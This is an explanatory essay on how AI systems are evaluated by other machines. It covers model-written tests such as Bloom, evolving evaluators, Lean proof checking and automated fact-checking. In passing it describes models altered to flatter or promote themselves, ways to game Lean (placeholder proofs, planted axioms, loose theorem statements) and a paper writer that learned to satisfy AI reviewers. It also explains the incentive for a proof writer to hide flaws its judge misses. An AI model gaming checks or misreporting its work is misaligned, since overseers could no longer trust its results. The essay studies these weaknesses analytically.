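SKATE removes most doubt about the answer key by limiting models to questions about what a program outputs. Gould and colleagues had six models from 2024 and 2025 play 50 rounds. In each round, every model tried to write a program whose output the others had to predict, and to supply nine wrong answers. The program counted only if it ran without error and differed enough from the model's earlier ones. Each model then answered repeatedly, choosing between the true output and a changing set of three wrong answers, until its success rate was reasonably certain. A rating system designed for competitive games turned the results into a ranking.

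Weaker models could test stronger ones in this way. Four weaker models wrote questions that separated Claude Sonnet 3.5 from the more capable Sonnet 4, and the ranking hardly changed when those two joined the game and wrote questions too. A model does not need to know the answer to a question it writes, because running the program produces the answer. Three of the six models began by writing questions they could not answer themselves.

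The models also seemed to write questions that suited them. When Gould and colleagues kept only the questions that the writer usually got right, one model had none left, and four of the other five outscored every rival on their own questions. However, this filter guarantees the writer a good score regardless of how its rivals do, so it would create some of the advantage even if no model favoured itself.

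People still chose the type of task, wrote the rules and the prompt, and decided how different a new question had to be. Gould and colleagues compared SKATE's rankings with published benchmark scores for five or six of the models, but nobody compared them with human judgment. The rank correlation with the benchmark scores was 0.92 for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.90 for GPQA Diamond. It was only 0.30 for a test they call BigBench Hard, although they cite BigCodeBench, a test of writing programs. If they used BigCodeBench, SKATE agreed least with the benchmark closest to its own subject.

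### Bloom and tests for a described behaviour

A program cannot check whether a model encourages a user's delusions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic that writes tests for this kind of behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour and can add example conversations. Models then work out what the researcher wants to measure and invent scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, such as a user claiming to communicate telepathically with a pet. The next stage plays the user and simulates any software that the tested model tries to use. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and Bloom reports the share that score at least 7.

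People decide which behaviour is worth measuring. They also choose the settings and read sample conversations before the full run to check whether the scenarios capture what they had in mind. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days, including this work, to produce tests of four behaviours, which they ran on 16 models.

To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of any model they tried. They had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two models. The comparison also didn't test whether the scenarios resemble what users actually do, only the scoring.

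There is no known correct figure for how often a model flatters people or promotes itself, so Gupta and colleagues made ten altered versions of Claude models, each instructed to behave oddly, and hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. The exception was the version instructed to promote itself, and the ordinary model turned out to do this about as often. This is useful evidence, but Bloom looked for each behaviour using the same description that the altered model had been given. It would be harder to recognise a trait that emerged in training and that nobody has described so precisely.

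The result also depends on which model runs the scenarios. One altered model became peppier as a conversation went on. When Opus 4.1 played the user, the gap between this model's score and the ordinary model's was about six points on the ten-point scale, but with GPT-5 it was about one. So anyone reporting a Bloom score should also give the settings that produced it. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check objective correctness, such as whether code works, because the judge may not be capable enough.

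### Tests that improve along with the system

Some AI systems improve by editing their own code. They score each new version on a test and build on the versions that do well. When Iacob and colleagues at Cambridge ran a long search of this kind against a fixed test, the search stalled. Once all the candidates were strong, their scores were too similar to show which was best. The group concluded in July 2026 that the quality of the test limits how much the system can improve.

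Their alternative is to let the evaluator improve too. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, named the method partly after a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial, though this version relies on test results instead of proofs. The search proceeds in periods called epochs:

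1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores every agent for the whole epoch.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and scores them on an *anchor*, a fixed held-out set with human or objective labels.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator if it has the better score on the anchor.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

The comparison in the third step uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. If an evaluator has been right S times and wrong F times, its score is a low percentile, such as the 5th, of the distribution

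Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

which describes how plausible each possible accuracy is, given those results. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples scores about 0.53, while one that is right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73. Both have been right 80% of the time, but the first may just have been lucky.

When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents, so erasing the scores was essential.

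On DeepSWE, the best agent from the Red Queen search passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, while the best from a search with a fixed evaluation passed 75.0%. The two searches looked about equally good at the same cost, but the fixed one then stopped finding better agents. Both used the benchmark's own tests, and the Red Queen search added an AI code reviewer that improved over time. Some of the gain may therefore come from simply having a reviewer, not from the reviewer's improvement.

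Scientific papers have no test suite, so the anchor was a set of decisions to accept or reject papers. AI reviewers evolved to match those decisions, and AI writers evolved to produce papers the reviewers would accept. With a similar amount of search, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of papers from the Red Queen writer and 21.8% from a writer trained against a fixed reviewer. All four accepted more of the Red Queen writer's papers, so it had not just learned to satisfy one reviewer. But their acceptance rates for that writer ranged from 2% to 81%, and no human reviewer read any of its papers. The result is better evidence that the writer learned to get papers accepted by AI reviewers than that it learned to do good science.

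The gains were smaller for Olympiad-style proofs. The best Red Queen system averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system, a difference well within the margin of error. The Red Queen system earned full marks less often, on 48.3% of attempts compared with 55.0%.

Changing the evaluator also let Iacob and colleagues correct a bias. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. In the Red Queen search, they collected the machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer, since replaced, had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting those papers. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates. Similar rates indicate fairness only if the two sets of papers are equally good, and nobody could judge that without human readers.

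### The price of a moving target

Changing a test keeps agents from exhausting it but makes their progress harder to measure. In a Red Queen search, an agent's score can fall when a stricter evaluator replaces the old one, even though the agent has not changed. An agent that scores 50% in a later round may therefore be better than one that scored 60% in an early round.

Iacob and colleagues' evidence that a changing evaluator helps therefore comes from fixed evaluations. They compare scores from different epochs only when those scores are tied to a fixed anchor. The paper writers and proof writers have no anchor of their own, so the researchers chose the best writers from each epoch and later scored them all with the same panel of judges.

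Changing the evaluator also takes extra computation, because old agents must be rescored. If the system rescored them all after each evaluation, the work would grow with the square of the length of the search. Iacob and colleagues allow the evaluator to change only at checkpoints that become steadily rarer. If each checkpoint comes twice as far into the search as the one before, the rescoring adds at most two evaluations for each one in the original search.

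The anchor keeps the evaluator from drifting, but like any set of reference labels, it can reward only what it already captures. Iacob and colleagues recognise this limit and propose keeping the anchor as a safeguard while adding other goals, such as equal strictness towards human and machine work. People would have to justify those goals without relying on the anchor. Iacob and colleagues also caution that their searches were short and that they have not yet tested whether the benefits build up over a longer run.

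Other model-written tests make comparison difficult too. SKATE rates each model relative to the other players, so a rating alone does not show whether the whole group has improved. Bloom usually writes different conversations each time, even with the same settings, although researchers can make it reuse exact prompts for tests with a single question and reply.

Some fixed tests are much harder to exhaust. Epoch AI recommends optimisation tasks, such as making numerical programs run faster, where a model can keep improving after it passes the best human result. It also recommends unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. People chose the goal in each case, and Epoch AI says suitable unsolved problems are hard to devise.

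## Checking mathematical proofs by machine

Mathematicians write proofs for each other and leave out steps an expert can fill in, but Lean, a programming language for mathematics, requires every step to be checked. An author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already checked. Lean is therefore a formal checker, which Chen and colleagues rank as the strongest kind of evaluator.

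Unlike a judge's approval, passing the kernel's check guarantees that a proof follows the rules, whoever wrote it. A language model may guess, explain its argument incorrectly and fail a thousand times before it produces a proof that passes. None of this weakens the result, because that proof had to satisfy the same rules as an expert's.

A careless or dishonest author can still mislead people who don't look at what the kernel accepted. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or change the definition of a term in the theorem. Epoch AI therefore checks proofs with Comparator, which the organisation behind Lean built to withstand attempts to cheat. Epoch AI also says that Lean itself surely contains bugs, but expects them to let a false proof through very rarely. Lean also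 can't prove that its own rules are consistent, a limit that follows from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but nothing in Lean checks the formal statement against what its author meant. Twin primes, which are prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, show how the two can come apart. Mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many such pairs, but nobody has proved it. Suppose someone formalises the conjecture like this:

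For every whole number n, there are primes p and q with n < p ≤ q ≤ p + 2.

This looks reasonable. If the pairs never run out, there must be one beyond any n. All primes above 2 are odd, so two different ones cannot be one apart, and "at most two apart" seems to mean the same as "exactly two apart". But the statement does not require p and q to be different, which makes a very short proof possible:

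1. Euclid proved that there is always a prime larger than n. Call it p.
2. Let q be the same number as p.
3. Then n < p, p ≤ q and q ≤ p + 2, as the statement requires.

For n = 100, both p and q can be 101. Every step of the proof is valid, so Lean would accept a coded version. But the proof establishes only that there are infinitely many primes, which mathematicians have known for more than two thousand years. If the theorem were named "twin prime conjecture", anyone who saw only that name and Lean's verdict would think a famous problem had been solved. Replacing the first ≤ with < restores the unsolved problem.

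A mathematician working on the conjecture would notice that this proof was far too easy. An automated search for any proof the kernel accepts does not check for that, and a faulty statement is often much easier to prove than the intended one.

### Unsolved problems stated in Lean

Epoch AI faced this risk with FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark it announced in September 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has catalogued 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996. Of these, 652 remain unsolved, and from them Bloom chose 68 that he considered both significant and difficult. A model scores a point by proving or disproving one of them in Lean. A faulty formal statement would damage the benchmark much as a wrong answer key would.

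Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI used AI to formalise the other 18. Epoch AI says these 18 statements are fairly simple and have passed its initial review, but warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may exist. It is looking for experts to review the statements further.

Errors in the formal statements would matter most in the problems that models solve. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Two statements as loose as the twin prime example, out of 68, could have produced that entire score. Such an easy loophole is unlikely, because GPT-6 Astra worked for 15 hours on one problem and 16 on the other, and four other strong models solved neither, but a subtler mismatch is still possible. GPT-6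 Astra solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets, so experts can start ruling out false successes by comparing five formal statements with Erdős's originals.

A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to solve the problem, or it may have solved it but been unable to write the solution in Lean within the budget. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages, and a later formal version took 1.2 million lines of code. The written proof could cite a deep theorem that the argument relied on, but Lean's standard library did not contain that theorem, so the formal version had to derive it from first principles.

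### What OpenAI's 722 manuscripts establish

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, each with a Lean proof. Quartz (2026) reported that the code contained no remaining `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. OpenAI credits the arguments to its model but takes responsibility for their correctness (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

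On 6 October, OpenAI followed with a much larger release that it had checked less thoroughly. The release consisted of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

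*OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 main results had no Lean proof. The Lean proofs may also not cover the companion papers that extend a family's main result or prove it another way.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. A faithful Lean version of the first paper would have failed at that step. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and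 clearer assumptions among the changes. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which can't be used as an estimate of the error rate because nobody had yet examined the whole collection.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts. Either way, the error was found only after publication. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean.

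Even a correct Lean proof may leave the published argument unchecked. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company released a written proof and a Lean formalisation. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They found that one lemma in the written proof claims a stronger inequality than the Lean code it cites, so the code does not verify the written version of that step.

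Hansen nevertheless thinks that the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Unlike the twin prime example, which had a sound proof of the wrong theorem, the theorem here appears to be right, but its published explanation remains unverified. Mathematicians who want to reuse the method will learn it from the paper and could repeat a mistake that the code does not contain.

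A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven notable, and only one of the 30 had a Lean proof.

### Teaching a model to grade written proofs

Until someone formalises the remaining results, experts have to read them, which is slow and fallible. In February 2026 OpenAI had a model attempt the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. The company first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. In October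 2026 it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced by the proof before releasing it.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and to judge them. Developers had previously improved models' mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and many theorems have no numerical answer to reward. Models trained with such rewards often accepted invalid proofs as valid.

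**A judge trained on expert scores.** Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The judge then learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward depended on the distance between the expert's score s and its own score s′:

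R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

If the expert had scored a proof 0, a judge would receive a reward of 0.5 for scoring it 0.5 and no reward for scoring it 1. The judge also had to follow a set format to receive any reward.

**A second judge that checks the reported flaws.** Under this reward, a judge could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. Experts therefore scored the judge's written analyses too, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a second judge, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating, so that reporting a nonexistent flaw could cancel the reward for a correct score.

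The average quality score of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its predictions of the experts' scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second judge assigned those quality scores, and the first had been trained to raise them. Some of the rise may therefore reflect habits that the second judge scores highly, rather than fewer invented flaws. New expert ratings of the analyses would distinguish between these explanations.

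**A proof writer rewarded for assessing itself accurately.** When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, the proof writer tended to call its work correct even where the judge easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made self-assessment part of its reward:

R = 0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self

R_proof is the judge's score for the proof. R_self is high when the writer's analysis of its proof is accurate and its own score is close to the judge's. If the judge gives a proof 0, a writer that rates it perfect gets no reward, while one that correctly describes the flaws gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1. The writer therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing its errors, and if it can't fix them, it gets more by reporting them.

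The incentive to be honest depends on the judge being right. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the judge misses. The writer can get the full reward by calling the proof perfect but only 0.76 by reporting the flaw, because the report contradicts the judge. The writer also begins each round of training as a copy of the judge, so it may well miss the same flaws.

**Automatic labels for new proofs.** As the writer improved, its errors became harder for the judge to find. The judge needed training on these proofs, but expert scoring was slow. Shao and colleagues replaced it with repeated checks:

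1. The judge analyses each proof several times independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the model makes several second-level assessments of that analysis. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the flaw.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof receives a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

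This works because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say their quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgment, but give no figures.

The rules give a proof a low score only if a flaw is confirmed, but a perfect score if no analysis finds one. If each analysis has a 20% chance of noticing an error, 20 independent analyses will all miss it only about 1% of the time. But if the judge cannot recognise that type of error, more analyses won't help. The faulty proof then receives a 1, and training on it teaches the next judge to accept the same error. This process is recursive self-improvement of evaluation, and in the last two rounds the only new outside evidence came from the quality checks.

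### How well the DeepSeek judge performed

The best evidence comes from 24 problems in three recent mathematics contests. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It used the reported flaws to revise the most promising proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proof.

| Contest | Problems | Fully solved | Share of points |
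|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 12 | 11 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score of 118 out of 120 exceeded the best human score of 90.

These results show that the whole system can produce correct proofs of difficult theorems, but they are weaker evidence of how often the judge accepts a wrong one. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses. On the others, the model typically identified the real flaws in its own work. This is encouraging, but only four of the 24 problems ended without a complete solution, so the judge had few wrong final proofs to catch. A more demanding test would include many plausible but faulty proofs, some of them by authors unrelated to the model.

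Shao and colleagues also report that their DeepSeek model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition. This evidence is much weaker, because their own judge marked the answers and they had trained the model to satisfy that judge. The same judge measured the improvement when the model revised its proofs of 31 Olympiad shortlist problems. Human experts marked the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems with published marking guidelines. The model beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the basic half of the problems and remained competitive on the advanced half.

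Later work gives little reason to expect a stronger judge to settle research-level disputes alone. The Red Queen search, which also improved its judges as it went, gained little on Olympiad proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts and receiving the answer that at least one of the high-profile results was "a serious hallucination". The essay does not establish whether that answer was correct, and settling it would take an expert review or a faithful formal proof.

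### Choosing between a formal checker and a judge

A judge can start work on any written proof immediately, including one that uses theorems nobody has formalised. Lean can check only what someone has translated into code, and the work this takes varies greatly. According to OpenAI's figures in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours to develop and another 17 to formalise and verify. The 1.2 million lines for the unit distance conjecture show how large a formal proof can become when the library lacks a theorem it needs. But once the code exists, anyone can rerun the check without trusting OpenAI.

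DeepSeek's method avoids translating proofs into a formal language but uses a lot of computation to check them. Its first 64 proofs of a contest problem require 4,096 analyses. Each round of revision then adds 512 new proofs, or up to 8,192 over 16 rounds. The analyses make an accepted proof more likely to be right, but a reader who doubts it still has to work through the argument.

A judge may miss a mistake in any line of a proof, whereas in Lean the main risk lies in the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof. A person who understands the original problem and can read Lean could find the fault in the twin prime example by checking one line, without reading the thousands or millions of lines that follow, which the kernel has already checked.

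That person needs both kinds of expertise, which few people have. If a model does the comparison instead, the value of the formal proof again depends on a judge's decision, even though the kernel has checked every step. Someone who also wants to rely on the written argument has to compare it with the code lemma by lemma, as Hansen's team did for Navier–Stokes.

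## Checking factual claims by machine

Wikipedia's article about the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal contained the ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996". So did the article in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) gives the shared error as an example of text that Grokipedia took from Wikipedia. A program that checked the date against both encyclopedias would find that they agree, but the second would add no evidence, because any mistake in Wikipedia's date would appear in Grokipedia too.

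Lean's kernel needs only a formal proof and the library it draws on, but a program that checks facts has to rely on outside sources, which may be mistaken, out of date or missing the relevant information. A claim may therefore be true even if the program finds no support for it. It may also be false despite matching the paper it cites, because, as *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out, that paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

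### SAFE and the "superhuman" claim

In 2024 Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Long-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE. VentureBeat describes how it works:

1. A language model splits a long answer into individual facts.
2. For each fact, the model sends queries to Google Search.
3. The model reads the results and decides whether they support the fact.

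Suppose an answer states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics. SAFE would check the birthplace, the number of prizes and the field separately. It should accept the first two and reject the third, because her second prize was in chemistry.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, on about 16,000 facts. SAFE's verdicts matched the workers' 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It also cost about a twentieth as much, although according to DailyAI it ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards. Wei and colleagues concluded that language models "can achieve superhuman rating performance".

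If SAFE and the crowd workers were correct whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93% of the facts and the crowd workers on at most 79%. The real figures are probably lower for both, because a mistake repeated on many websites could mislead a person as easily as a model, and the sample of disagreements left out errors that both made.

Gary Marcus, a researcher who often criticises claims about AI, objected to the word "superhuman". He wrote that it seemed to mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker" and compared it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. ForkLog quotes a fuller version of his post, in which he adds that he had read the paper quickly and could not learn much about the human subjects. VentureBeat agreed that the claim needed a comparison with expert fact-checkers. It did not make clear who settled the 100 disagreements, and the claim depends on those decisions.

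Averaged ratings from crowd workers can be a high standard. Nieman Lab (2020) reported on a study in which 1,128 Americans rated the accuracy of 207 news articles from the headline and opening sentence alone, while three professional fact-checkers researched the articles in full. The average rating of ten laypeople, balanced by political party, tracked the fact-checkers' average as closely as the fact-checkers tracked one another. Averaging cancels much of the error in individual ratings, so the average of ten crowd workers is much harder to beat than a single worker's rating.

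### Tests against experts

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 models could reproduce more than 6,000 of these verdicts. They scored the models with macro F1, which measures how well a model finds the claims that belong under each verdict without including others, and counts all six verdicts equally. A perfect score is 1.

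Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, and models trained to reason at length did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with it and rarely cited a web page. GPT-4o achieved the best result, 0.90, when DeVerna and colleagues gave it summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was nearly always among those supplied, so GPT-4o had to do little more than recognise the matching article and copy its verdict. Ordinary web search offered a similar shortcut. The two GPT models with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 44% and 46% of their answers. Finding an existing fact-check is useful, because false claims often circulate for years after they are debunked. But it is poor evidence that a model can judge a claim nobody has checked yet, and if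 PolitiFact made a mistake, a model that copied it would be marked correct.

DeVerna and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The claims the models checked were in English and about American politics, which may be an easy case. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) used claims in several languages and on a range of topics, and found models particularly weak on factual statements and on languages poorly represented in their training data.

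Huang and colleagues removed the shortcut by using claims with no published verdict, taken from long research reports that AI systems had written by searching and combining many papers. PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory chose reports on questions they had posed, in areas where they had published. They then rated about 40 claims per report. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers, and most of these were real sentences that the researchers had altered to introduce an error. The specialists knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they got only 60.8% of them right.

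They then looked at the verdicts and evidence of an AI agent and decided whether to change their own. The published percentages correspond to 143 hidden claims:

| | Correct verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 87 | 60.8% |
| First AI agent alone | 104 | 72.7% |
| Specialists after auditing the first agent | 115 | 80.4% |
| Specialists after auditing two stronger agents as well | 130 | 90.9% |

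In the first audit, the specialists adopted 32 of the agent's correct verdicts and rejected 19 wrong ones. The agent persuaded them to abandon a correct verdict only four times. The specialists and the agent were both initially wrong on 16 claims, and the audit corrected none of them.

This is stronger evidence than the SAFE study that a machine can check facts better than people, because the people were specialists and the correct answers did not depend on anyone's later judgment. However, 120 of the 143 claims contained a planted error, so a checker that rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists also had limited time, and Huang and colleagues say verifying a single claim can take hours.

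SAFE was right on only 55.9% of 621 claims in the benchmark that came out of this work, even though it ran on GPT-4.1, a much newer model than the one it first used. About three in five of the claims were well supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher. SAFE relies on short search-engine extracts, while the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a whole paper. Checkers of this kind often reject a claim when the search finds nothing useful, and SAFE accepted only 41% of the claims it should have accepted.

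Huang and colleagues' own agent reads the documents it finds and searches them for further details. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, costing $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% with GPT-5. These scores are probably too high, because the specialists had revised the benchmark's labels after reading the same agent's arguments. They also can't be compared directly with the specialists' 60.8%, which was measured on a different set of claims.

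### Why most flags can be wrong

False claims are common in these test sets but may be rare in ordinary use, which greatly affects how far anyone should trust a warning from the checker. Suppose a checker checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. It catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
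| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is

cp / (cp + w(1 − p))

where p is the share of claims that are false, c the share of false claims that the checker catches, and w the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. If half of the 1,000 claims were false, the same checker would raise 450 flags, and 400 of them (89%) would be correct. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a checker's usefulness here. This one gives the right verdict on 89.5% of the claims, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 95%.

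The checker could still be useful to an editor, who would review 135 claims instead of 1,000 but miss ten false ones. Publishing the flags without review would be much worse, because it would label 95 true claims as false. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants believed true headlines less when an AI checker had mislabelled them as false, and believed false headlines more when the checker was unsure.

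A second checker could remove many of the wrong flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 32 of the 40 correct flags and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if the two checkers' errors were correlated, for example because both consulted the same mistaken articles, the second could confirm all 95 wrong flags, which would then look more trustworthy because two checkers had agreed on them.

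### Fact-checking on X

Users of the social network X can ask Grok whether a post is true, and it replies in public without an editor checking the answer. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed about 1.67 million such requests in English, sent to Grok and to Perplexity, a competing AI service, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so even an excellent checker would fall well short of 100% on this measure. Agreement rates for the versions of Grok that xAI offers to software developers did not differ significantly from the rate among the fact-checkers, which suggests that the underlying models could do better than the bot on X did.

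Grok's main advantages are speed and coverage. On X's Community Notes, volunteers write corrections and other users rate them. *Fact-check?* (2026) compared the two systems on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok typically replied within about a minute. Only 968 of the posts (about 3%) displayed a community note, and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

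Language models can write community notes too. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares 1,614 notes that an AI writer published during a three-month trial with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. People who had rated every note on a post gave the AI notes higher scores for helpfulness. These scores measure what readers found useful, and readers may not notice an error in a clear, confidently worded note. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI note writer that gave the wrong date for a video of a "No Kings" protest and posted a correction only after people could already have read the wrong note.

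### Grokipedia

Grok writes Grokipedia's articles and chooses the sources that support them. xAI launched the encyclopedia on 27 October 2025, and Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the text.

Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly all that existed at launch, and compared them with Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects. More than half carried a notice that Grokipedia had adapted them from Wikipedia. The researchers compared sources using a list in which Wikipedia's editors grade publications whose reliability they often debate. In Grokipedia, 5.5% of articles cited at least one source that the editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% in Wikipedia. Part of this ninefold gap arises because Grokipedia's articles were longer and had about twice as many citations.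 As a share of all citations, blacklisted sources were less than four times as common in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Grokipedia's blacklisted sources included the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, which it cited 42 times and Wikipedia did not cite.

Wikipedia's editors wrote the list used to grade both encyclopedias, which favours Wikipedia. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, although he did the study independently. A separate set of ratings, based on expert assessments of news sites, also puts Wikipedia ahead, but by a smaller margin. Highly rated sites received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

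Some findings favoured Grokipedia. Of its 100 most-cited websites, 19 were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Some of its articles were also easier to read, such as one that summarised an actress's career where Wikipedia only listed her films.

Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, reached a different conclusion about academic sources. An updated version of their study uses articles collected in September 2026. They matched 1,000 of the most frequently revised Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts and had a language model sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types. Academic works' share of citations was about 2.7 times as large in Wikipedia as in Grokipedia. News reports accounted for 43.5% of citations in Wikipedia and 30.9% in Grokipedia. The share for posts, personal blogs and other material from private individuals was 4.9 times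 as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia.

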